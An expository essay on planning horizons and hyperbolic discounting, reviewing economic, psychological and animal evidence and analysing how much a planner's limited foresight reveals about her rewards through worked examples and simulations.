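A sophisticated planner with a short window is harder to make sense of. On the straight road, with N three steps away, the walker with a horizon of 3 wants N but will walk past it. To foresee this she would have to know about F, which her window is supposed to hide from her. The naive version is the natural one if the window is a limit on how far ahead she can think. But if she knows about F and simply doesn't care about rewards more than three steps away, she can foresee her change of mind and would give something up to commit herself to N.

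### A hyperbolic update that produces no reversals

Chan and colleagues model hyperbolic discounting with an update that divides r + V by 1 + kV. The update goes back to Alexander and Brown's *Hyperbolically Discounted Temporal Difference Learning* (2010), but in the form Chan and colleagues use, it doesn't produce preference reversals between single rewards.

On a step without any reward, the update turns V into V/(1 + kV). The reciprocals are simpler, since 1/V turns into 1/V + k. A reward of size r has V = r on the step where the planner collects it, so t steps earlier

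1/V = 1/r + kt, which gives V = r/(1 + krt).

The reciprocal, 1/V, grows by k per step whatever the reward's size, so the gap between two reciprocals never changes. On the road, 1/V is 1/4 + kt for N and 1/10 + k(t + 3) for F. F's reciprocal minus N's is 3k − 0.15, which does not depend on t. The walker therefore prefers F at every distance if k is below 0.05, and N at every distance if k is above 0.05.

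This doesn't contradict Strotz's theorem, which assumes that a reward's weight depends only on its delay. Here the weight also depends on the reward's size, and the larger reward loses weight faster with delay, by just enough to keep the ranking of the two rewards fixed.

The same thing happens with many other step-by-step rules. If today's value depends only on tomorrow's value, and a higher value tomorrow always means a higher value today, then whichever option is ahead stays ahead. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe this as discounting that starts over at each transition. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* gives a related warning about applying the ordinary hyperbolic formula one step at a time. With k = 1, a reward ten time units away has a weight of 1/11 if the formula is applied once to the whole delay, but (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, if it is applied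 separately to each unit. Applying it to each unit is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5.

At the gym, the planner who uses the update with k = 1 values buying a membership at about −0.38, so she goes home. If she already had a membership, she would exercise, because she values exercising at (−16 + 30)/(1 + 30), or about 0.45. The hyperbolic discounter with the same k wants to buy a membership but then doesn't want to exercise. The update also has the strange effect that adding a later reward can lower the total value. With k = 1, collecting 4 now is worth 4 if nothing follows, but only 14/11, or about 1.3, if a reward of 10 follows on the next step.

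Alexander and Brown's own version corrects for this dependence on size. It divides kV by the reward that the planner expects on that trial, because larger rewards would otherwise lose value too fast (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014, *Discounting of reward sequences*). With this correction, 1/V grows by k divided by the expected reward. If each option has its own expected reward, a single reward is worth r/(1 + kt) and the reversals return. If both options use the same expected reward, the correction only rescales k and there are still no reversals.

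This seems to explain a disagreement about the model. Alexander and Brown present it as an account of preference reversals. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested it along with three other models that compute values step by step, and found that only their own, which keeps many exponential estimates with different values of γ and averages them, could precommit. Zarr and colleagues reply that in unpublished simulations the Alexander and Brown model does precommit if the expected reward is the amount still to come rather than the total for the trial.

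Chan and colleagues leave out the correction, as do van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) when they discuss the recursion in *General non-linear Bellman equations*. Chan and colleagues' findings about simulated "hyperbolic" people therefore apply to planners who discount large rewards more steeply than small ones and don't switch between single rewards as time passes. The findings may not apply to people who do switch.

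Zarr and colleagues also tested the corrected model on 25 people, nearly all of them students. The participants made hypothetical choices between a sum of money now and three payments of $1,000 spread over the coming years. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results fitted their choices better (p < 0.001) than the Alexander and Brown model, in which later payments affect how steeply earlier ones are discounted.

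### The evidence for hyperbolic discounting

Participants in discounting studies are usually told about both rewards, so they don't have to search for the $110 available tomorrow. These studies measure willingness to wait, and they provide little evidence about how many steps ahead a person plans when she has to find the rewards herself.

In a well-known 1981 study, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 today. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers as $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. These imply yearly discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate for every wait. In another set of questions, the implied rate was 345% for a one-month wait and 19% for a ten-year wait. The simple hyperbola fits better, though not perfectly. The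 first three answers imply values of k of 4, 3 and about 1.9 per year, so k falls by about half while the exponential rate falls by more than three quarters.

Falling rates of this kind do not show that anyone will change her mind. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that an exponential discounter can give exactly the same answers as a hyperbolic one when every question compares a fixed reward now with a single larger reward later. She only has to value the rewards differently. If r is the fixed reward, she replaces each reward R by

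g(R) = r · exp(η(R/r − 1)), with η = −ln γ / k.

She then accepts R after T steps in place of r now exactly when R/r is greater than 1 + kT, which is the hyperbolic rule. (As printed, the formula also gives a reward of zero a positive value, so one has to set g(0) to zero separately.) With r = 4, γ = 0.9 and k = 2, a reward of 10 counts as about 4.33. On the straight road this walker compares 4 with 0.729 × 4.33, or about 3.16, so she intends to take N at every distance. The hyperbolic walker gives the same answers to all the now-or-later questions, but she intends to take F until she is one step from N.

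Stronger evidence comes from choices in which both rewards are delayed. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur reported an experiment in which pigeons chose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a set delay and 6 seconds of access after an adjustable one. He lengthened the adjustable delay when a bird favoured the larger amount and shortened it when the bird favoured the smaller, until the two were about equally attractive. The theories differ in how far the larger reward can recede when the smaller one does. With the walker's rewards, the delays at which N and F are worth the same satisfy

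- exponential: delay of F = delay of N + ln 2.5 / (−ln γ)
- hyperbolic: delay of F = 2.5 × delay of N + 1.5/k

Each extra step before N allows one extra step before F in the first case and two and a half in the second. In Mazur's birds, each second added to the smaller amount's delay increased the larger amount's delay by more than one second, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

Humans reverse their preferences as well. In the usual example, given by Evans and colleagues, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Green, Fristoe and Myerson showed in 1994 that people who prefer a smaller, sooner sum of money tend to switch to the larger, later one when both are delayed by the same amount. A year later Kirby and Herrnstein offered people real rewards, and 34 of their 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one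 as both delays became shorter. Hyperbolic discounting predicts reversals in this direction, while a fixed window predicts the opposite.

The curve measured in one set of questions should also predict where a person switches. The walker switches at 2 − 1/k steps from N, so a more impatient walker switches earlier on the road. Pope and colleagues found something like this in 2019. Smokers, who had higher values of k on average, needed longer delays before they preferred the larger reward. That result holds for groups, but a direct link between one person's k and her switching point has been much harder to establish.

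### Doubts about the hyperbola

Thaler's questions all start from today, so a longer delay is also a longer interval. Daniel Read pointed out in 2001 that people may discount more when they consider a stretch of time in pieces than when they consider it whole, and called this subadditive discounting. Suppose someone wants 20% more money for any eight-month wait, whenever it begins. For three such waits in a row, she would want about 73% more. If she asks for only 50% more for a single 24-month wait, her discount rate seems to fall with delay, although she is equally impatient about each of the three periods. Read compared 24-month intervals with the eight-month periods that make them up. In three experiments he found strong subadditivity and no sign that people were more patient about the later periods.

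This is a serious objection to evidence like Thaler's, but a weaker one to the reversal experiments, which keep the interval between the two rewards the same and change only when it starts. The two sets of results may be compatible if most of the extra impatience concerns rewards that are almost immediate, since eight-month intervals are too coarse to show it.

Ariel Rubinstein's challenge of 2003 covers reversals as well. He proposed that people often don't discount at all. They compare the options feature by feature, and if two delays look alike while the amounts don't, they go by the amounts. Thirty days and 31 days look alike, so people take the $110. Today and tomorrow don't look alike, and the comparison is no longer so easy. Rubinstein also devised pairs of questions on which this procedure and hyperbolic discounting should lead to different answers, and many people answered in ways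 that hyperbolic discounting rules out. If he is right, a fitted k summarises how someone compares numbers in a questionnaire, and there is no reason to expect it to describe her on a road or in front of a doughnut shop. (Other explanations derive the hyperbolic curve from noise in people's judgments or from the complexity of valuing delayed rewards.)

In the largest study, *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) put questions in local currencies to more than 13,000 people in 61 countries. They looked for five departures from exponential discounting, including extra impatience about the present and subadditivity, and found them at consistent rates across very different populations, so the departures are probably not peculiar to Western students. The results don't single out hyperbolic discounting as the cause, because a discount function that depends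 only on delay can't produce subadditivity.

Some people seem to discount exponentially in some tasks. In Zarr and colleagues' study, the exponential model fitted best for 7 of the 25 participants, more than any other single model. One of six hyperbolic models fitted best for the other 18, but testing six made it more likely that one of them would fit best. On average, the exponential model didn't fit significantly worse than the simplest hyperbolic one (p = 0.51). Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006), in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, used a task in which waiting for one reward left less time for later ones. Exponential discounting earned the most in that task, and most participants discounted exponentially. The form of discounting, like planning depth, may therefore depend partly on the task.

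Reversals may also have causes other than the passage of time. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) found that people who discount money steeply are more likely to have several unhealthy habits. They were less convinced that hyperbolic discounting explains why people break their own resolutions, since lapses often follow a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette, or a change in how the person feels. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe how a person's deliberate planning could discount exponentially while a reflex, like the one that seems to make people stop planning when they come to a large loss, makes anything within reach more appealing.

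On the straight road, a walker with γ = 0.9 values F at 7.29 when she reaches N. If seeing N raises its value from 4 to 8, she takes it, although at every earlier step she intended to walk on. Her choices look like those of a hyperbolic discounter. To tell the two apart, an onlooker could cover N so that she knows it is there but can't see it. A hyperbolic discounter will still stop, but a walker who was tempted by the sight of N will go on to F.

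## Can limited foresight produce hyperbolic discounting?

A patient person with limited foresight can look like a hyperbolic discounter. She may picture distant rewards less clearly than near ones and so respond to them less. Or her horizon may vary from choice to choice, so that distant rewards count only some of the time. Either way, the average weight on a reward can come out as exactly 1/(1 + kt), although she has no preference for getting things early. (A single fixed horizon can't do this, because it produces reversals in the opposite direction.)

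### Blurred forecasts

The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and that this is why future pleasures look small. Gabaix and Laibson (2017) model this idea in *Myopia and Discounting*. Their planner wants as much reward as possible and doesn't discount it for coming later, but she doesn't know what a reward will be worth to her, so she has to imagine it.

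Suppose a reward at delay t is truly worth u. Her forecast is s = u + ε, where the error ε is zero on average and has variance σₜ². She also has a prior, an idea of what rewards of this sort are usually worth, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². If both are normally distributed, Bayes' rule has her weight each source by one over its variance. The forecast's share of the total weight is then

D(t) = (1/σₜ²) / (1/σₜ² + 1/σᵤ²) = 1 / (1 + σₜ²/σᵤ²)

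and her best estimate is μ + D(t) · (s − μ). The noisier the forecast, the closer the estimate stays to the prior mean. Over many forecasts the errors cancel, so on average she values the reward at μ + D(t) · (u − μ). With a prior mean of zero this is simply D(t) · u, the true value times a weight that falls with delay.

The hyperbola comes from an assumption about the noise. If every step of delay adds an independent error with the same variance σ², then σₜ² = σ²t, and

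D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/σᵤ².

The shape of the discount curve depends on how the variance of the forecast noise grows with delay. The discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance grows linearly or more slowly. Discounting is exponential only if the variance grows as (e^(ρt) − 1) · σᵤ², which Gabaix and Laibson consider an implausibly strong assumption. They assume linear growth rather than measure it, so the exact hyperbola is less certain than the general point that noisy forecasts make people look impatient.

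Suppose the walker's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and each step adds noise with a variance of 50, so that α = 2. From the fork, she values N at 4/5 = 0.8 and F at 10/11 ≈ 0.91 on average. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 would assign the same values, but the walker would happily wait for F if she knew what it was worth.

A prior mean of zero is convenient but not essential. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who spots a distant pothole that will do 4 units of damage. Swerving is as bad for her as 2 units of damage. Most potholes do about 1 unit, so her prior mean is 1. Her prior variance is 1 and her noise variance is 9, so on average she expects damage of 1 + 3/10 = 1.3. She drives on because she mistakes this pothole for an ordinary one, even though she cares about the damage as much as anyone.

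With a positive prior mean, small rewards can look better from further away. If the walker expects rewards on such roads to be worth 6, N seems worth 5.6 from two steps away and 4 when she reaches it. A true discounter never overvalues a distant reward like this, so here the two accounts make different predictions. When the prior mean is zero, they predict the same choices between early and late rewards. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an analyst who fits a standard discounting model to their planner's choices will recover D(t) and report it as the planner's taste for early rewards.

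### Changes of mind without a wish for commitment

On the straight road, where F lies three steps beyond N, the patient walker tends to change her mind in the same direction as a hyperbolic discounter. From far off, both rewards are blurred to a similar degree, and F's greater size gives it a slight edge. When she reaches N, she sees it clearly, while her estimate of F is still close to zero. With the numbers above, she prefers N with probability 45% from five steps away, 53% from one step away and 93% once she is there. (Gabaix and Laibson write that everyone eventually takes the earlier reward. On their own formula it is only most people, because the forecast of the later reward is still noisy.)

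A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would pay to stop her later self from taking N. The patient walker would not, because she and her later self both want the largest reward, and her later self will know more about what lies ahead. Committing now would mean deciding with worse information, so she would need payment to give up an option. In their many-period version, Gabaix and Laibson assume that the planner acts as if she will learn nothing new, so she expects to stick to her plan and has no use for commitment.

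Information would help her. If someone she trusts tells her that F is worth 10, she walks on, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who already knows this still stops at N. Enke and Graeber report a similar result in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*. People who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

Demand for commitment therefore looks like a good test, and it seems to be low. Gabaix and Laibson observe that businesses sell little commitment for its own sake. Personal trainers and website blockers are the usual exceptions, but few people use them. Mortgages force people to save, but only as a by-product. Experimenters have persuaded people to accept limits on their later choices, but in most of the experiments that Gabaix and Laibson cite, demand was weak and people would pay little or nothing for the limits.

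Low demand for commitment is evidence that people are not sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, but they could still be naive ones, who see no reason to bind themselves. A person who accepts a commitment also doesn't necessarily have a self-control problem. She may have misunderstood the offer, and there is experimental evidence that noise and confusion can inflate measured demand.

Gabaix and Laibson suggest watching what people do as they gain experience. People with a self-control problem should eventually notice it and want ways to commit themselves in advance. People with poor foresight should get better at forecasting and behave more patiently, without wanting to be bound. They cite an experiment in which people divided a chore between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to think about it first had a discount rate 16 percentage points lower. Monkeys seemed to discount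 rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little in a task that resembled foraging. Both results fit poor foresight better than a fixed taste, though neither study followed its subjects long enough to see whether they came to want commitment.

### Varying horizons and varying discount rates

Limited foresight can also give hyperbolic weights without noise in the forecasts. Suppose the walker draws a new horizon for every choice, and the probability that it reaches delay t is 1/(1 + kt). A reward at delay t gets a weight of 1 if her horizon reaches it and 0 otherwise, so its average weight is 1/(1 + kt).

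If her search stopped with the same probability after every step, as in the simplest pruning model that Huys and colleagues fitted, the average weights would be exponential. For hyperbolic weights, the probability of stopping has to fall as the search goes on. With k = 1, the search stops before delay 1 with probability 1/2. If it continues, it stops before delay 2 with probability 1/3, and if it continues again, it stops before delay 3 with probability 1/4. Perhaps people search like this, since someone who has already thought several steps ahead may be in a thoughtful mood. But a varying horizon can reproduce any set of weights that starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so a hyperbolic average is no evidence for this mechanism in particular.

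A mixture of exponential discounters gives the same curve. Write the weight of a reward as e^(−λt), where λ is the discount rate, and suppose that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The average weight is

∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Peter Sozou derived this result in 1998 for a planner who is patient but fears that a promised reward will disappear. If she knew the rate at which rewards disappear, she would discount exponentially. Since she doesn't, she averages over the possible rates. The high rates matter mostly at short delays, because a reward that has survived for a long time probably faces a low one.

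Such a planner need not change her mind as time passes. After s steps in which nothing has disappeared, she has learned that the rate is probably low, and her k falls to k/(1 + ks). Suppose she starts five steps from N with k = 2. She values F about 1.6 times as much as N. When she reaches N, her k has fallen to 2/11, so she compares 4 with about 6.5. F is still worth 1.6 times as much, so she continues toward F. Her answers to a questionnaire would look hyperbolic, but she keeps to her plan. She changes her mind only if she forgets what she has learned and starts again with k = 2 at every step. The planner in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model does reverse her preferences, because she averages the same set of exponential estimates each time she chooses.

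Planners with the same average weights can make different choices on average. Each choice depends on which reward has the higher weighted value at the time, and averaging the weights first can change which reward that is. All four rows in the table below have average weights of 1/(1 + 2t), but the share of choices that go to F differs greatly.

| Share choosing F on the straight road | 5 steps from N | 1 step from N | At N |
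|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic discounter, k = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Patient walker with blurred forecasts | 55% | 47% | 7% |
| Varying horizons, counting only walkers who see a reward | 65% | 33% | 14% |
| Exponential discounters with varying rates | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The exponential discounters never change their minds. Those with λ below about 0.31 prefer F at every distance, and the rest prefer N. An analyst who predicted their choices from the average of their weights would expect all of them to plan on taking F when they are five steps away, but only 14% do.

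The row for varying horizons is the same whether each walker draws a new horizon for every choice or always keeps the same one. If horizons are permanent, nobody switches from F to N, because anyone who can see F from far away can still see it from nearby. The share choosing F falls because walkers with short horizons have no preference at first, then choose N when it comes into view. An observer who questioned different people at each distance would find what looked like hyperbolic reversals, even though the only walkers who reversed their preference switched from N to F.

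The size of the rewards also matters less than you would expect from the average weights. At the original fork, a walker who draws a new horizon for every choice and tosses a coin when she sees no reward goes right 49% of the time, whether F is worth 10 or 1,000.

### The same arithmetic without the wait

All these explanations involve the future. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked whether people would show the hyperbolic pattern in a problem that did not.

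In the experiment, 500 people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, by choosing between the payment and a list of smaller, sooner sums. They also valued immediate payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4% of what remained. About half of the participants did the shrinking problems first. These problems require much the same reasoning as exponential discounting, but they have a correct answer. Fifty dollars shrunk 12 times is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, and any other valuation can only lose the participant money.

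People made hyperbolic errors, valuing the money too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. When they valued delayed payments, each extra year of delay reduced their implied yearly discount rate by 5.6 percentage points. In the shrinking problems, each extra 12 shrinkings reduced it by 4.8 points, 86% as much.

Economists often measure present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards, with a model that gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward at delay t a weight of βδᵗ. If β is below 1, every delayed reward loses the same fixed share of its weight. Enke and colleagues estimated a β of 0.85 in the shrinking problems. Researchers would normally read that as strong present bias, but none of the payments involved a delay.

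People who gave low values in one task also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the problems. Enke and colleagues take this as a sign that the same errors drive answers in both tasks. The correlation is high for this field, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation could also come from how people fill in lists, since someone who always switches near the middle will respond too little to both delays and shrinkings.

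Three further experiments make it less likely that this explanation is complete. Another 645 people valued delayed payments and said how sure they were of each answer. As the delay rose from about one month to 84 months, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 for answers that people doubted, but only by a factor of 2 for answers they were sure of. When people were sure and also gave the same answer twice, the fall was only about a tenth as large as in the other decisions. These payments were hypothetical, but doubt had a similar effect among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers. Answers also became more hyperbolic when the experimenters made the problems harder for 302 people, who had 25 seconds to read amounts or dates written as arithmetic, such as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)−12" for $40.

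These results support the claim that people can look hyperbolic without having hyperbolic tastes. They give less support to the mechanism Gabaix and Laibson propose, because working out what $50 shrunk 12 times is worth doesn't require imagining the future. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty lies in combining an amount with a number of steps, and that models based on noisy forecasts need to be reinterpreted.

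The mathematics of shrinkage may still apply after this change. Enke and colleagues found that in both tasks, people were less certain and their answers varied more when there were more steps. If people's calculations get noisier with more steps, and people lean towards a middling answer when unsure, they will undervalue money that has shrunk a few times and overvalue money that has shrunk many times. The prior mean must then be a middling sum rather than zero, since shrinkage towards zero would never make anyone overvalue the money.

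### Do people who plan further discount less?

If poor foresight causes impatience, people who plan well should discount less. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017) tested this with 168 people in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*. Participants made two choices in a row in a task similar to the one Keramati and colleagues used. The task shows how far people consider the consequences of their first choice. Participants also chose between hypothetical sums of money now and larger sums later.

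Solway and colleagues analysed the results in 24 ways. They varied the model of planning, the discount function and the assumed spread of discount rates, and they looked at their two groups of participants separately and together. None of these analyses showed a relationship between planning and discounting. In the larger group, people did the two tasks up to 674 days apart, which might have hidden a link, but the 51 people who did both on the same day showed none either.

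Another experiment, in which 32 people did a similar pair of tasks, found a more limited link. The researchers used response times as well as choices to separate deliberation from an automatic lean towards one option. Planning was unrelated to the ordinary discount rate (r = −0.07), as in the larger study, but it correlated with the measure of deliberation (r = 0.33, p = 0.033). With 32 people, that p-value corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. It is reasonable to think that planning relates only to deliberate patience, since people can also be patient out of habit, but the evidence is weak.

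*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compares discounting with another sign of foresight, trying unfamiliar options more often when many choices remain and the information can be used. People who discounted steeply showed a smaller increase, as one would expect if they ignored the future. But this was mainly because they sought out the unfamiliar option even when they had only one choice left and could not use the information, which short-sightedness doesn't explain.

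Age differences also pose a problem for the theory. Gabaix and Laibson predict that older people will discount less because experience improves their forecasts, and they cite evidence that older people do discount less. But *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that older adults planned about 1.5 steps ahead, compared with about 2.2 for young adults. Experience may improve people's estimates of what a reward is worth without helping them plan further ahead.

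The evidence is better that measured patience depends on how people handle information. *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (Reeck et al., 2017) found that encouraging participants to compare the options feature by feature substantially reduced their discounting, although most of them said it had not changed their behaviour. The weak links with planning tasks may simply mean that a money questionnaire requires little planning, since both rewards are on the screen and nobody has to search for a route to them.

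### Present bias as a real taste

Economists who regard present bias as a real taste can point to a result from Enke and colleagues themselves. Some of their problems kept the interval between two payments the same but moved both payments four to six months into the future. A present-biased person should become more patient once neither payment is immediate, and people did, by about 4 percentage points a year. In the matching shrinking problems, the change went the other way, by a similar amount. The increase in patience was also unrelated to how unsure people were, and it was no larger in harder problems.

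Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain this part of the pattern, and Enke and colleagues accept it as a sign of true present bias. It is much smaller than the bias that researchers infer from the shape of the whole discount curve. Forecasting noise could in principle still produce it, since Gabaix and Laibson's planner also grows more patient when both rewards are moved further into the future. But if doubt about an answer reflects that noise, people with more doubt should have shown a larger effect, and they didn't.

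A second reply is that money is a poor way to measure a taste for immediate pleasure. People can save what they receive today or borrow against what they will receive next year, so they have little reason to feel tempted by an early payment. Food and unpleasant work are better tests, because people experience them at a particular time. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to choices about food or work, but they see no reason why those choices would be easier to think through.

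Animals' choices are harder to explain with the error accounts. Mazur's pigeons had waited for the same rewards repeatedly, so they had ample opportunity to learn what the larger one was worth, and the task required no multiplication. Their choices still fitted a hyperbola better than an exponential. One could answer that the birds never understood how the task worked, as with the monkeys that seemed impatient at a computer. An experimenter could test this by giving the pigeons the same delays in a task that resembled foraging and checking whether the hyperbolic pattern remained.

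## How does the planning horizon change how much behaviour varies with preferences?

A short planning horizon can make a person's behaviour reveal more about her preferences, or less. If a large distant reward would lead a far-sighted person to do the same thing whatever she thought of the smaller rewards nearby, a short-sighted person's behaviour can reveal more about how she values those smaller rewards. But it reveals less about rewards beyond her horizon. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew how a short-sighted person planned could sometimes infer her rewards more accurately than those of a perfectly rational person.

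The observer must know how the walker plans, because watching her with the wrong model can leave the observer worse off than not watching at all. For now, we assume the observer knows her horizon exactly and is unsure only about her rewards.

### Measuring what behaviour reveals

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log P(θ), where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, since two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one.

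The mutual information between the reward function θ and the policy π is the amount by which the observer's uncertainty falls, on average, when the observer learns the policy:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

No inference method can gain more than this mutual information on average. It equals H(π) − H(π | θ), which is how much the policy varies overall minus how much it varies when the rewards stay the same. A planner that never randomises returns one policy for each reward function, so the second term is zero and the mutual information is the entropy of the policy. How much such a person's behaviour reveals about her preferences therefore depends only on how much it varies with them.

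For people who do randomise, the subtraction matters. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reports on a task in which people choose repeatedly between two machines with uncertain payoffs. Their choices were more variable when they had more choices ahead of them, and a standard model attributed much of this to decision noise. If that is right, the extra variability gives an observer no extra information about what people want. ("Horizon" in that task means the number of choices left, which is not the same as how far ahead someone plans.)

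### The fork with uncertain rewards

Suppose F is worth 10, as before, and the observer thinks N is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. The right-hand path is the main road, and the walker keeps to it unless she sees a reason to leave it.

With a horizon of 5 she always goes right, because 10 is more than N could be worth. Her choice reveals nothing about N, so the mutual information is 0 bits. With a horizon of 3 she goes left if N is worth anything at all, and keeps to the main road if it is worth 0. The observer will see her go left with probability 3/4, and the mutual information is

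−¼ log ¼ − ¾ log ¾ = 0.811 bits, or 0.562 nats,

out of the 2 bits that the observer lacks. When she keeps to the main road, the observer knows that N is worth 0. When she goes left, the observer has ruled out 0 but can't tell 1 from 3. The habit of keeping to the main road contributes a good deal here. If she tossed a coin whenever she saw nothing, a single walk would reveal only 0.29 bits.

Suppose instead that the observer knows N is worth 3 and thinks F is equally likely to be worth 0, 2, 4 or 8. The far-sighted walker goes left in two of these cases and right in the other two, so her choice gives the observer 1 bit of information about F's value. The walker with a horizon of 3 doesn't consider F when she plans, so she goes left in all four cases and her choice gives no information about its value.

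A short horizon can make behaviour less informative about near rewards as well as far ones. If the far reward F is worth 10 and the near reward N might be worth 0, 5, 15 or 20, the far-sighted walker's choices reveal more about N than the short-sighted walker's do.

| What the observer thinks possible | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| N is 0, 1, 2 or 3; F is 10 | 0 bits | 0.811 bits |
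| N is 0, 5, 15 or 20; F is 10 | 1 bit | 0.811 bits |
| N is 3; F is 0, 2, 4 or 8 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| N is 0, 1, 2 or 3; F is 0, 2, 4 or 8 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |

The far-sighted walker's choice depends on whether N is worth more than F, while the short-sighted walker's depends on whether N is worth more than nothing. An observer learns more from whichever choice was harder to predict. In the last row, where all sixteen combinations are equally likely, the observer learns the same amount from each walker, but learns only about N from the short-sighted one and about how N compares with F from the far-sighted one.

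### Simulated people in random environments

Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part of the Bellman update at a time. Two were short-sighted, one with a lower γ and the other stopping after h updates. A third used the hyperbolic update that produces no reversals between single rewards. Of the other five, one chose noisily, one overestimated its control over events, one was too optimistic or pessimistic, one distorted gains and losses, and one gave more weight to the best moment of an experience than to the total. Each planner had an adjustable setting for how far it departed from rationality.

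They simulated people because an experimenter can't assign someone a bias, and nobody can independently check what is inferred about a real person's reward function. That is a good reason, but it means the results describe what people's actions would reveal if they planned like the simulated planners. Kim and colleagues have since fitted planners of limited depth to real people's behaviour in crossing and driving tasks, but they judged the models mainly by how well they predicted actions, which doesn't show how much the actions revealed about rewards.

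The first experiment used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three states gave a reward when the agent left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions, or 6 bits of uncertainty. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, with a correct model of how the agent planned. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true rewards. On average, log loss equals the observer's remaining uncertainty.

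With enough data, every kind of irrationality except the distortion of gains and losses had at least one setting that made inference better than it was with the rational planner (p < 0.001 for each at 30 steps). The advantage grew as the observer saw more behaviour. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

The comparison somewhat favours the irrational planners, because Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each from the same results, and the rational planner has no setting to adjust. The low p-values are also unsurprising with hundreds of thousands of simulated observations. A short horizon was not among the three most informative departures from rationality, which were optimism, noise and a tendency to underestimate one's control over events.

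In the second environment, a person crosses a five-by-five grid of slippery ice. She moves in her intended direction 80% of the time and slides to one side otherwise. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Two squares hold rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there are 25 possible reward functions. In one example, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases. A person who counts only five rewards ahead (a horizon of 4, on the convention used here) goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0.

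This is the first fork again, with a distant reward of 4 and a near reward of 0 or 1. The short-sighted person's choice reveals information about her preferences, but she gets 1 when she could have had 4.

### The merging driver

The third experiment used a simulated road. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane and maintain a speed of 1.2, but two cars in that lane are travelling at 0.8. Her reward function is a weighted sum of penalties for driving at the wrong speed, straying from the middle of a lane and coming close to a collision. The observer knows all the weights except the one on speed, which is equally likely to be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

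Chan and colleagues modelled the driver as a fixed-window planner with a horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps, counting the present one. They also tried a second method of inference, which looks for the single set of weights that makes the observed trajectory most likely. They scored the recovered weights in two ways. The first was cosine similarity, which is 1 if the recovered weights have the same proportions as the true ones. The second was how well a driver following the recovered weights would do, on a scale where the best possible trajectory scores 1 and driving straight on at a constant speed scores 0.

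| Horizon | Information gain (nats) | Similarity to the true weights | Return from the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars regardless of her weight on speed. With a horizon of 3 or 5, she merged if the weight was small but went off the road to overtake the car in front if it was large enough. Presumably she gained speed immediately, while most of the penalty for leaving the road came later.

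The measured information gain is 0.696 nats for the driver with a horizon of 3 and 0.562 nats for the driver with a horizon of 5. If four equally likely weights split two and two between overtaking and merging, the gain would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A split of one and three would give 0.562 nats, the same as for the short-sighted walker at the first fork. It seems, then, that the driver with a horizon of 3 overtook when the weight was 2 or 4, and the driver with a horizon of 5 only when it was 4, so their behaviour differed only when the weight was 2.

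With so few weights, the result depends heavily on which ones the observer considers possible. If the weights had been 4, 8, 16 and 32, the drivers with short horizons would probably have overtaken every time and revealed almost nothing. The driver with a horizon of 7 would perhaps have started to overtake somewhere in that range, which would have made her the most informative of the three.

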